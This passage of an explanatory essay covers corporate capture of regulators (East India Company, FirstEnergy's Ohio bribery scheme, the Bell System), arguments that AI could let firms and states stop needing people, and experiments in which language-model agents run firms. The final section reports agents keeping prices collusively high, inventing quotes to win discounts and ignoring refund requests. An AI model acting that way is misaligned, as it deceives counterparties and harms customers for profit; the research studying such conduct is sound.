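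Political influence therefore won the Company better terms and more time, but it couldn't stop the state from taking control. The Company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years, and Parliament kept removing privileges. Parliament ended the monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and made the Company stop trading altogether in 1833. Many of the Company's own Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and in 1858, 85 years after the Regulating Act, the Crown took over its territory and army.

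### FirstEnergy and House Bill 6

FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities were protected from competition because the customers they delivered electricity to could not choose another network. Its subsidiary FirstEnergy Solutions had to compete to sell power and was losing money on two nuclear plants. The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Householder* (2025) describes how executives sought a political rescue after an attempt in Washington failed.

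Larry Householder wanted to become Speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives and needed money to elect loyal candidates. In January 2017, over two dinners in Washington, he and the company's executives discussed how they could help each other. His strategist then set up Generation Now, a type of non-profit organisation that does not have to name its donors. The scheme went as follows:

1. **Winning the House.** FirstEnergy pledged $1 million and paid it in four instalments. In October 2018 a lobbyist slid a $400,000 cheque across a table to Householder while they discussed the company's needs. All but one of his candidates won their primaries, and those who reached the House made him Speaker in January 2019.
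2. **Passing the law.** Company executives edited drafts of the bailout bill, which a lobbyist carried back and forth on paper to avoid leaving a trace. FirstEnergy paid Generation Now about $15 million over two months, partly for advertisements. House Bill 6 became law in July 2019.
3. **Stopping a referendum.** Opponents had 90 days to collect about 265,000 signatures and put the law to a vote. Between August and October, FirstEnergy and its affiliates sent Generation Now about $38 million. People working for Householder's side harassed signature collectors, and lobbyists tried to hire away the firms that employed them. Delays over the wording of the petition left opponents only 54 days, and they ran out of time.

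FirstEnergy's chief executive, Chuck Jones, described the law in a message as a big bet that had paid off. The company spent $60 million and stood to gain $1.3 billion, or about $22 for each dollar spent. The spending would have been worthwhile even if it had raised the chance of a bailout by only 5 percentage points.

The scheme failed because Tyler Fehrman, who worked for the signature firm, refused a bribe. The lobbyist Matthew Borges had offered to clear Fehrman's debts in return for inside information. Fehrman went to the FBI and recorded later conversations. After arrests in July 2020, a court blocked the nuclear charge before customers began paying it, and the legislature repealed that part of the law in 2021. The law's subsidies for two old coal plants ended only in 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives.

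In 2021, FirstEnergy admitted paying millions to Householder's organisation and $4.3 million to a second official, according to *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio). The second official was Sam Randazzo, who received the money shortly before becoming the state's chief utility regulator. If a jury accepts the prosecutors' account, FirstEnergy captured its regulator by paying him. Randazzo denied the charges and died in 2024 before trial.

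FirstEnergy paid a $230 million federal penalty, and WYSU (2024), an Ohio radio station, reported another $20 million deal with the state. In November 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio found that the utilities had illegally used customers' money to support the competitive subsidiary (*PUCO orders FirstEnergy utilities pay $250 million penalty, issue customer refunds*, 2025). Customers who couldn't leave had therefore been supporting a business that was losing in the market. The commission also made the utilities pay back three times the $59.996 million spent on House Bill 6.

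A settlement in January 2026 replaced those orders. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, values it at about $280 million (*OCC Settlement Secures $280 million in Restitution for FirstEnergy Consumers*, 2026), while News 5 Cleveland reports $249 million in refunds and $20 million for poorer households. The advocate had originally asked for $544 million (*OCC’s Five-Year Fight Pays Off*).

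These penalties may be too small to deter another company. Taking the higher figure, the three settlements total about $530 million. Suppose a firm spends $60 million on a similar scheme. If it isn't caught, it keeps $1.3 billion, for a gain of $1.24 billion. If it is caught, it gets nothing and pays the $530 million, for a loss of $590 million. The scheme is therefore profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 68%. Including legal fees, other fines and damage to the firm's reputation would lower that threshold.

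Prison may worry managers more than fines worry shareholders. In 2023 a jury convicted Householder, the former Ohio House speaker, and Borges, a lobbyist. The judge sentenced Householder to 20 years and Borges to 5. The Supreme Court let both convictions stand in April 2026. Householder's lawyer said he would seek a presidential pardon, and Borges is due for release on 12 November (Associated Press, *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker’s and lobbyist’s convictions*, 2026).

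No jury has convicted the executives. The state trial of Jones and the former vice president Michael Dowling ended in March 2026 without a verdict, after nine days of deliberation. In June a grand jury reindicted them on a combined 22 counts (ABC News, *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme*, 2026). In July the state's attorney general expected a new trial in the autumn (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial*, 2026). Both men deny wrongdoing. They also face federal charges of corrupting FirstEnergy itself for personal gain (WYSU, 2025, quoting the indictment).

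The judge excluded the company's admission that it had paid Randazzo for favours, so the first jury never heard it. Kowalski, in *What to expect as Ohio utility corruption trial heads for a do-over*, also quotes a former regulator who thinks the jurors may have been confused because prosecutors explained too little about how utility regulation works. The complexity of regulation helps a protected firm even without bribery, because few outsiders can tell an ordinary charge on an electricity bill from an improper one.

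### The Bell System

AT&T is a much more favorable example of a protected firm. For most of the twentieth century it owned the Bell System, which ran more than four fifths of the country's telephones, nearly all long-distance lines and the factories that made the equipment. In the years before the First World War, its president Theodore Vail had accepted public regulation, effectively in exchange for avoiding competition. Regulators limited the company's profits, and it promised service for everyone.

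AT&T largely kept the promise. About 93% of American households had a telephone by 1980, and high long-distance prices helped keep local service cheap. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947 and a practical solar cell in 1954. Claude Shannon also worked out the mathematical theory of information there.

Because AT&T could not keep profits above a cap, it gave up little by spending money on such research, just as Alchian and Kessel's gas company gave up little by buying thick carpets. AT&T also had a political reason to spend generously, because good service and famous inventions made its monopoly easier to defend.

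Competition also helped spread telephones. After Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies opened, many in small towns that Bell had ignored. The number of telephones in the country grew from fewer than 300,000 at that time to about six million by 1907, and roughly half of those were outside the Bell System.

AT&T later kept rivals out by barring customers from attaching other companies' devices to its telephones. One such device was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. The federal regulator sided with AT&T in 1955, but an appeals court overturned the decision a year later.

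The government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its equipment factories. The Defense Department opposed a breakup because it relied on the company's engineers, who were also managing a nuclear weapons laboratory. In a 1956 settlement, known as a consent decree, AT&T kept the factories but agreed to stay out of most other industries and to license its existing patents free of charge.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to estimate how much the monopoly had held back other inventors. They compared how often other companies' later patents cited 7,820 Bell patents with how often they cited similar patents from the same years and fields that the decree didn't affect. Citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% over the first five years, largely because of small and young companies.

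The increase came only from outside telecommunications. In Bell's own industry, free patents made no detectable difference, because newcomers could use Bell's inventions but couldn't sell equipment to Bell, which bought from its own factories. Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, but the contrast between industries is hard to explain otherwise. Although Bell Labs was extremely inventive, AT&T's control of its market stopped others from building on the lab's inventions.

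Competition came slowly. In 1968 the regulator allowed customers to connect other companies' equipment to AT&T's network, and in 1969 it let a small firm called MCI build a long-distance link between Chicago and St. Louis. The government sued AT&T again in 1974. In 1976 AT&T persuaded nearly 200 members of Congress to back a bill that would have protected its monopoly, but the bill failed. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies to settle the suit. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that telecommunications patenting grew after the breakup, mainly among companies that had never belonged to Bell.

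### What the state had of its own

All three firms tried to influence the people who made their rules. They met very different states.

| | Revenue | Information | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | It collected Bengal's taxes, and London wanted a share | Its own reports, months old on arrival | Its own army |
| FirstEnergy | Ohio didn't need its money, but Householder did | Hidden until an informant came forward | Police and prosecutors it didn't control |
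| Bell System | The government had its own | Regulators relied on Bell's figures until rivals appeared | The government's own, though the military needed Bell's engineers |

Whether a firm had armed force behind it probably mattered most to the people living under it. Nobody in Bengal could arrest the East India Company's tax collectors, whereas federal agents could arrest the Speaker of the Ohio House. The rubber companies in the Congo had their own militias and the support of an army, and they behaved even worse than the East India Company.

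Ministers who expected £400,000 a year from the East India Company had a reason to keep it in business, even while they distrusted it. Ohio's government had no such reason to protect FirstEnergy, but one politician's campaign depended on the company's money. A state can therefore be financially independent of a firm while the people running it are not.

Three famous cases can't prove a general rule, especially since the public seldom hears about influence that works. The Bell System also suggests a fourth kind of dependence, in which the government relies on a firm's skills. AT&T had no army and paid taxes like other companies, yet it kept its factories in 1956 partly because the military didn't want to lose the expertise of AT&T's employees.

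The state learned what firms were doing mostly from individuals. Fehrman was one, and Householder's strategist and one of FirstEnergy's lobbyists pleaded guilty and described the scheme to the jury. The East India Company could not have held India without Indian soldiers, and it lost India after they rebelled. A firm that needed fewer people to carry money, edit bills or guard a province would have fewer people who could refuse or report what it was doing.

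## Arguments that AI firms will stop needing people

Several writers argue that AI will let firms and governments stop needing people who could refuse to serve them. No large company yet runs without people, so these writers rely mostly on comparisons, especially with states that depend on oil revenue.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people mainly because they gain from it. The argument has four steps:

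1. Governments and companies invest in people partly because people bring in taxes or profits, and partly because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling.
2. AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply than people would remove the economic reason. A government gains no tax revenue by educating children who will never earn a wage, and a company gains no profit by hiring them.
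3. AI would weaken the political reason too, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones could detect most threats early and defeat an uprising.
4. The firms that own the AI would earn rents from work done throughout the economy, and governments would live on taxes from those firms. Both would come to resemble a rentier state, which lives mainly on resource income rather than on taxing its people's work. Many such states neglect their people.

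There is good evidence that companies treat workers better when they need them. Drago and Laine give the example of technology firms that do their engineers' laundry because an unhappy engineer may leave for a competitor. United Fruit built schools for much the same reason, and in the model of its effects on Costa Rica, the company would have left the country worse off if workers had been half as mobile. Firms that won valuable patents raised pay for staff who were hard to replace and for hardly anyone else.

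The argument applies less well to governments. Rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Pensioners vote, so leaders have a reason to please them. Even if AI made people's work worthless, governments could still have a reason to care about their welfare, as long as elections still matter.

*The Intelligence Curse* identifies the source of a state's revenue as one sign to watch. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their business customers supplied similar shares elsewhere, governments would depend much less on taxing people's wages.

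Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to staff the wells, the ministries and the army. AI would keep improving and could eventually take over those jobs as well. They think parents' lasting preference for human teachers wouldn't help much, because somebody has to pay the teachers, and a government that no longer gains from education has less reason to fund schools.

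### What oil states did with the money

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a single autocratic ruler for decades, and between 1995 and 2014 each earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89.

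The comparison is imperfect because child death rates in both countries fell by about 150 per thousand, and Oman has exported oil since the 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea's boom began only in the 1990s. But by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had received oil money for about fifteen years, and a young child there was still about twelve times as likely to die as one in Oman. Resource income clearly doesn't determine how a government treats its people.

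Eibl and Hertog (2023) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they fear being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, a rebellion in Oman's southern region of Dhofar threatened the Sultan, and the government responded with public services as well as force. Eibl and Hertog also compared welfare in states around the world that faced such threats with welfare in similar states that didn't, and concluded that threats make oil-rich rulers more generous.

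This supports Drago and Laine's claim that leaders respond to threats. It also shows that rulers can have reason to please people whose work they don't need, because those people can still rebel. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who has bought off a rebellion can return to repression later, and that AI would make rebellion hopeless. For autocracies, their argument depends almost entirely on the prediction that AI would make rebellion hopeless. Oil states provide no evidence for that prediction, because they have all relied on human soldiers and police.

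Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine credit its institutions, which were democratic and fairly free of corruption before anyone found oil. They cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They also quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry and finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy Norway.

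On that evidence, today's established democracies might handle AI income more like Norway than like Equatorial Guinea. But Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so its record isn't evidence of how a democracy would behave if it no longer needed them.

Some of the other examples are weaker. Drago and Laine mention the $24 trillion of untapped minerals in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people are very poor. Minerals still in the ground bring a government no income, and long wars would have made the country poor anyway. *Position*, a paper on taxing AI (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

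### How a firm differs from a state

An AI firm earns a secure rent only if something, such as scarce chips or a large lead, keeps rivals from catching up. Otherwise, rivals can build a similar model and the firm's customers can switch to it. An oilfield, by contrast, belongs to whoever holds the concession. An oil state also sells to foreigners, and its citizens can't choose another government without emigrating.

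Most shareholders would welcome a smaller wage bill, so the more important difference between a firm and a rentier state is that a firm usually answers to courts and a government. The East India Company and the Congo rubber companies behaved like the worst rentier states where no independent government had authority over them.

Firms also have narrower duties than states. A company that stops hiring doesn't leave people without schools or courts. The harm depends on whether they can find other work and whether a government supports them.

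The rentier comparison therefore fits the government that taxes AI firms better than it fits the firms. Drago and Laine's argument holds only if firms stop needing workers and governments also lose the will to make firms share. If only the first happens, AI firms might end up like the oil companies in Norway, which employ relatively few people and pay a 78% tax on their profits.

### Gradual disempowerment

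Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that anyone wants to neglect people or seize power. They argue that people influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly by being needed. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If wages disappear, people will lose most of the money they use to influence what firms produce.

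Competition makes this hard to stop. Suppose a firm has sales of $1 million a year and a profit of $50,000. It employs ten junior staff at $50,000 each, and an AI system can do each job for $10,000. Replacing them would save $400,000. If its rivals do this and pass the saving on to customers, the firm has to cut its prices until its sales bring in $600,000. It will then lose $350,000 a year if its managers choose to keep the staff.

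A protected firm can keep its prices and staff as they are and still earn $50,000, or it can replace the staff and earn $450,000. Competition would almost force it to automate and pass the saving on to customers, but without competition its owners keep whatever it saves. The lack of pressure that made old monopolies inefficient could therefore save some jobs for a while, if the owners allow it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures. A firm can copy an AI system in moments, while training a person takes years. Employers must follow rules on wages, safety and social security when they hire people, but few such rules apply to AI. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to acquire, which would make them easier to replace.

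Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a government taxed the winners and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living just as it stopped depending on them for taxes. AI firms would also have plenty of money to influence the government.

If AI firms stop needing people, people might grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the world's resources, or they might be unable to afford food and housing in a very productive economy. The second outcome is more speculative because private savings, public support and political resistance would all have to fail.

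### Why the two arguments lead to different remedies

Drago and Laine want to keep people useful and to spread control of AI widely. They favour tools that make workers more productive, cheap open models, and personal AI systems that earn money for the individuals they serve. They would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They oppose pausing AI or putting it under one authority, because the people in charge would have little reason to care about anyone else. They also want strong defences against AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks, since a disaster could persuade governments to centralise control.

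Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on rules that bind every firm, such as human oversight of important decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. If rivalry drives firms to replace people, giving more firms powerful AI could speed up the process. Countries would have to coordinate, because one that held back alone could fall behind. But Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, since firms would gain a lot by getting around them.

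Drago and Laine also expect competition to push firms to stop hiring juniors, then to dismiss managers, and in a few cases to run without any employees. Their plan to spread AI widely could therefore increase the pressure they fear, unless people working with AI outperform AI working alone. They think people with AI will have this advantage for at least a few years, and they want to extend that period. A commenter on a later post by Raymond Douglas, a lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubted that such efforts would delay full automation much, because better tools for people mostly come from more capable AI.

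In that post, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, Douglas warns against treating competition as the whole problem. Some harmful patterns spread without it. For example, an addictive drug can ruin people without giving anyone a competitive advantage, and officials in a single world government could still win influence through flattery and vote-buying. By the same reasoning, an AI firm with no rivals could still have departments that fought to expand and managers who rewarded flattery. Protection from competition would remove one reason for the firm to dismiss people without giving it a reason to serve them.

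### Cheap goods, shares, votes and buyers

Critics expect people to do well anyway, partly because AI may increase production faster than it reduces people's share of total income. If that share fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew to twenty times its size, people's income would double. Competition among AI firms would help by pushing them to pass savings on to customers.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that some things can't become abundant in this way. If AI firms outbid people for land and energy, housing and food could become expensive while software is almost free. The doubling is also an average, and someone with no wage, savings or benefits would receive none of it. Cheap goods make it easier to support people without ensuring that anyone does.

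People could also live off shares in the firms that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to industrialists. The example is better evidence that owners can lose power than that they become poor, since many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations. Douglas doubts that property rights would hold by default and notes that many models assume they will. More immediately, people would have to acquire the shares while they still had wages to buy them with.

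The power to tax is harder to dismiss, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Drago and Laine reply that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay its citizens an income might fall behind others. AI firms could also lobby against the tax. FirstEnergy's bailout shows that money can achieve a lot in politics, and that courts and legislators can later undo what it achieves. These are reasons to think that the power to tax could erode, but they don't show that it must.

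The need for buyers gives a single firm only a very weak incentive to keep people earning. If it pays a worker $50,000 and the worker spends $100 on its products, it would make no sense to keep the worker for the sake of the $100. Each firm would prefer other firms to pay the wages. Drago and Laine add that companies could sell to one another, to governments and to the rich, so that much of the economy would no longer involve ordinary consumers.

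Even so, supermarkets and phone companies would lose a lot if most people became poor. They couldn't fix this by keeping unnecessary staff, but they might support taxing AI firms to give their own customers money to spend. Costa Rica's coffee growers protected banana workers' freedom to move for similarly selfish reasons. These companies would be most useful as allies early on, while they were still rich enough to have influence.

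### Whether corporations are already misaligned superintelligences

Others respond that the danger comes from companies and markets, and that AI only adds to it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers: "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Some people go further and call corporations misaligned superintelligences, meaning they are already more capable than any person and pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

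*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, compares the two ability by ability. Companies far outperform individuals at tasks that can be divided among many people. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But if Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its best player. A company doesn't think faster than its employees, and it can't copy the most talented ones.

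Companies also don't pursue their goals single-mindedly. Tobacco companies did enormous harm, but their executives still cared about their own lives and about staying out of prison. Executives can be lazy too, as Hicks expected of monopolists. One person can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following.

The claim is therefore wrong about today's companies, but most of the differences between them and a superintelligence exist because companies are made up of people. An AI-run firm could copy its best manager, make decisions much faster and employ nobody who feared prison or might go to the FBI, as Tyler Fehrman did in Ohio. The comparison exaggerates what Boeing can do, but it helps identify the restraints a firm could lose by replacing its managers with AI. Arbital also warns against concluding that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a company.

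### A model of an AI monopolist

The arguments so far say little about who gains and loses while AI is still spreading. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, study this with a model in which a single firm may control AI. It makes these assumptions:

- AI can fully replace one group of workers, such as customer service staff and routine coders.
- Building AI takes workers from another group, such as engineers, who could also do useful work elsewhere.
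- Wages adjust until everyone has a job, so replaceable workers lose pay rather than employment.
- The AI monopolist takes into account how its decisions affect wages, while all other producers compete.

A third group, which includes doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it. Their pay rises in line with the economy, so Jackson and Kanik leave them out when they study taxes. In their main numerical example of monopoly, the economy produces

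output = 100 × √((S + X) × C)

Here S is the labour of replaceable workers, X is the work done by AI, and C is the labour of engineers who aren't building AI. There is one unit of replaceable workers and one of engineers. Before AI, output is 100 and each group earns 50. An engineer who builds AI supplies as much work as A replaceable workers, and AI becomes worth using once A exceeds 1.

As in the earlier bargaining example with a machine, the price of AI limits what a replaceable worker can earn, even in jobs that no AI has taken. The table gives the results for several values of A.

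| A | Output with competition | Output with a monopoly | Replaceable workers' loss under monopoly | Monopolist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100.1 | 100.1 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 106 | 105 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 125 | 119 | 15 | 12 |
| 9 | 167 | 149 | 23 | 29 |

Even a tax that took all of the monopolist's profit couldn't compensate replaceable workers at first. When AI has just become worth using, the monopolist sells little of it and earns only a small margin on each sale, so its profit is tiny, but the wage cut already affects all replaceable workers. When A is 1.1, these workers lose about twenty times what the monopolist gains. The monopolist's profit exceeds their loss only when A reaches about 5.9.

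Until then, the government would also have to tax the engineers, whose pay rises. A tax on engineers alone would be enough at every stage, because total wages go up.

The government could instead cap the price of AI at the competitive level. Suppose A is 4. Under the monopoly, replaceable workers earn 35, engineers earn 72 and the monopolist makes 12. The cap makes AI cheaper, so replaceable workers' pay falls to 25 while engineers' pay rises to 100. The cap alone therefore harms the people who most need help. But it also raises output from 119 to 125, which leaves more to share.

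If the government also guarantees replaceable workers their old income of 50, engineers keep 75 under the cap. Without the cap they would keep 57, or 63 if the government took half of the monopolist's profit to help pay for the guarantee. Every worker can be better off with the cap if the government actually makes the transfers.

The AI monopolist, with its secure rent, slows the fall in replaceable workers' wages. It restricts the supply of AI to keep the price high, and as a side effect the high price protects the people who compete with AI.

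Jackson and Kanik find that a 100% profit tax would work as well as a price cap, but only because they assume that a monopolist with nothing to gain would choose the competitive output. Alchian and Kessel's work on firms with capped profits suggests that the monopolist's managers might spend the money on themselves instead. The model also leaves open whether the prospect of a monopoly encourages firms to develop better AI, and it doesn't include the rents that workers lose when automation removes unusually well-paid jobs.

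The biggest difference from Drago and Laine's scenario is that building AI still takes human engineers. If AI could do that work too, the gains would go to the owners of scarce things such as chips, energy and land. Jackson and Kanik note that a government could tax those owners in the same way. But the owners would be fewer and richer than the engineers, and probably better at resisting the tax.

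### Which restraint each proposal would restore

Proposals for sharing AI's gains differ in who would have power over AI firms.

| Proposal | Who or what would restrain the firm | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Price cap | A regulator, in place of rivals | Knowing what AI costs to supply |
| Profit tax | The government | Large profits that the firm can't move abroad |
| Token tax | Governments of the countries where people use AI | Accurate records of use |
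| Collective bargaining over data | People who could refuse to supply information | AI firms still needing new human work |
| Windfall clause | The firm's own promise, backed by courts | The firm being unable to cancel it |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. With a 10% token tax, a company would pay 10 cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. Irwin and colleagues suggest that the cloud company running the model should verify the count. If it couldn't verify the count from the outside, it would apply a standard rate, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's workings. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, so a company couldn't avoid it by recording its profits elsewhere. Models that users run on their own machines would be harder to tax.

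A more serious weakness is that the tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay nothing on the tokens it used, so the tax would do little to protect their jobs. The AI firm might also pass the cost on to consumers, especially if they had no other provider. A government funded by token taxes would depend on AI use instead of wages, which is the condition that Drago and Laine fear.

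Economists also disagree about when to start taxing AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that the best time is when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual work. The replaceable workers that Jackson and Kanik describe need compensation as soon as AI starts to lower their pay, which could be much earlier.

Collective bargaining over data comes closest to restoring pressure from workers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and others negotiate as groups over how AI firms may use their work. A writer who refuses alone achieves little, because information is easy to copy and the firm can use someone else's work. A large group could demand payment or limits on how firms use the resulting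 AI.

Antitrust law is one obstacle, since it may treat sellers who bargain together as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators to clarify what such groups may do. They doubt that ordinary regulation would be enough, given AI firms' political influence. They also think open models would leave power with whoever had the best systems or the most capital. But their proposal works only while AI firms want something that people can withhold. It gives people little leverage over material that firms have already copied, and it gives none to a driver or cleaner whose work produces no data that an AI firm needs.

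A windfall clause is a firm's advance promise to share its profits above some very high level. Such a promise costs little while enormous profits seem unlikely, so a firm may be willing to make it early. OpenAI originally limited what its investors could earn and planned to distribute anything above the limit for everyone's benefit. By April 2025, Drago and Laine were reporting that it was changing its structure to remove the limit. A promise like this is therefore weak if the firm can easily amend it. In Jackson and Kanik's model, workers' losses also come well before large profits, so a windfall clause would pay nothing when people first needed it.

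Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and must pay part of its income directly to citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. A fund that already owned the shares wouldn't depend on an AI firm's goodwill, though citizens would still need enough political power to stop the government from keeping the money.

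## Experiments in which AI agents run firms

Researchers can put a language model in charge of a firm and see what it does, rather than comparing AI firms with oil states. They give the model some money, a goal such as maximising profit, and tools for setting prices, ordering stock and sending messages. Software simulates the customers, and other models often act as rivals and suppliers. Researchers log every price and message, so they can see whom a model lied to or overcharged, which they can seldom learn from the records of real companies.

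Agents in these tests have kept prices high without being told to, invented quotes to get discounts and ignored customers who asked for refunds. Other agents in the same position behaved much better. Nearly all the agents were competing or had a profit target, so the tests are weaker evidence of how a firm with secure rents would behave.

### Two sellers that never talk

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and their instructions didn't mention cooperation.

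Each unit cost 1 to make. Under the experiment's demand formula, two firms that each maximize their profit in a single round charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 each. If one owner controlled both, they would charge about 1.93 and earn about 34 each. Two separate firms find that higher price hard to keep, because one that cuts its price to 1.66 earns about 41 for a round, while the other's profit falls to 20. But if the other firm responds with a price war that takes both back to 1.47, the firm that cut its price first gains 7 once and then earns over 11 less in every later round than if both had kept the higher price.

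The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Fish and colleagues ran 21 trials with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermined profit, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. The other stated that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were lower but still above the competitive level. When asked, agents given the first set also said that lower prices sell more. The main results held up with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

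To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the trials, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the next round. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that such notes can raise prices, but weaker evidence that they usually do, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

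Airlines, including Delta, have begun to use generative AI for pricing, so the finding matters for competition law. That law mainly targets agreements, and these agents never made one. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an American antitrust official, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

### When the high prices break down

Real competitors rarely use identical software with identical instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, to test how much this matters. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

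| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one older trial-and-error algorithm | 2 to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

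A short-sighted seller weakens collusion because it gains immediately from a price cut and gives little weight to later retaliation. A seller with poor data can't tell whether its rival has cheated, so it can't credibly threaten to punish cheating. A difference in ability between the sellers had almost no effect on collusion, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

The results for four and five sellers are reassuring about ordinary markets, but less so about markets that a few large firms control. Two or three firms that buy the same model and give it similar instructions are close to the conditions in which prices stayed highest. AI pricing might help such firms share control of prices, as the large American firms Eichner described did.

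### Whether anyone enforces the high price

Firms may also keep prices high out of habit, whereas members of a true cartel do so because the others would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such punishment by copying a market mid-run and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy. If the other also drops to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, the price cut must have caused the response.

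They used the test to study reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the profitable ones more likely. They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against three kinds of opponent:

- **Copies of itself.** The model learned to add about half a unit to its cost, close to the competitive price, and to ignore its rival.
- **A rival that copied its last price.** It learned to keep its price at the monopoly level, but it never punished a cut.
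- **A rival that kept undercutting.** It learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this agent then kept prices near the monopoly level, and in four of nine training runs they also enforced them.

Two agents of the second kind earned the same cartel profits as two of the third, even though cheating between them would have gone unpunished. Someone looking only at prices couldn't have told the two pairs apart. A costly price war would have stopped the persistent undercutter, but none of the models learned this because they hardly ever tried one.

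Tran and Yu also tested models that had instructions but no special training. Only one of the nine models punished price cuts, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. In Fish and colleagues' set-up, GPT-5.2 did respond to a price cut with a cut of about the same size, though only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. A stronger model may be better at running a real cartel, but eight sessions are too few to be sure.

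If a price is high because of a threat, a regulator has to make the threat fail. If it's high because of a habit the AI agent learned in training, new instructions or retraining might be enough.

### What brought prices down

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in the same two-seller market, using another open model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The results below are for the instructions that stressed profit, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

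| Remedy | Where prices ended up |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 |
| Damages deducted from profit, growing with the overcharge | 0.08 |
| A third seller | −0.37 |

Seeing that high prices had become less profitable was enough to change the agents' behaviour, even though they didn't know the formula for the damages. The third seller picked prices at random around the old competitive level and didn't try to undercut anyone, yet its presence pushed the others' prices below the competitive price for the new market. Each result comes from only seven runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

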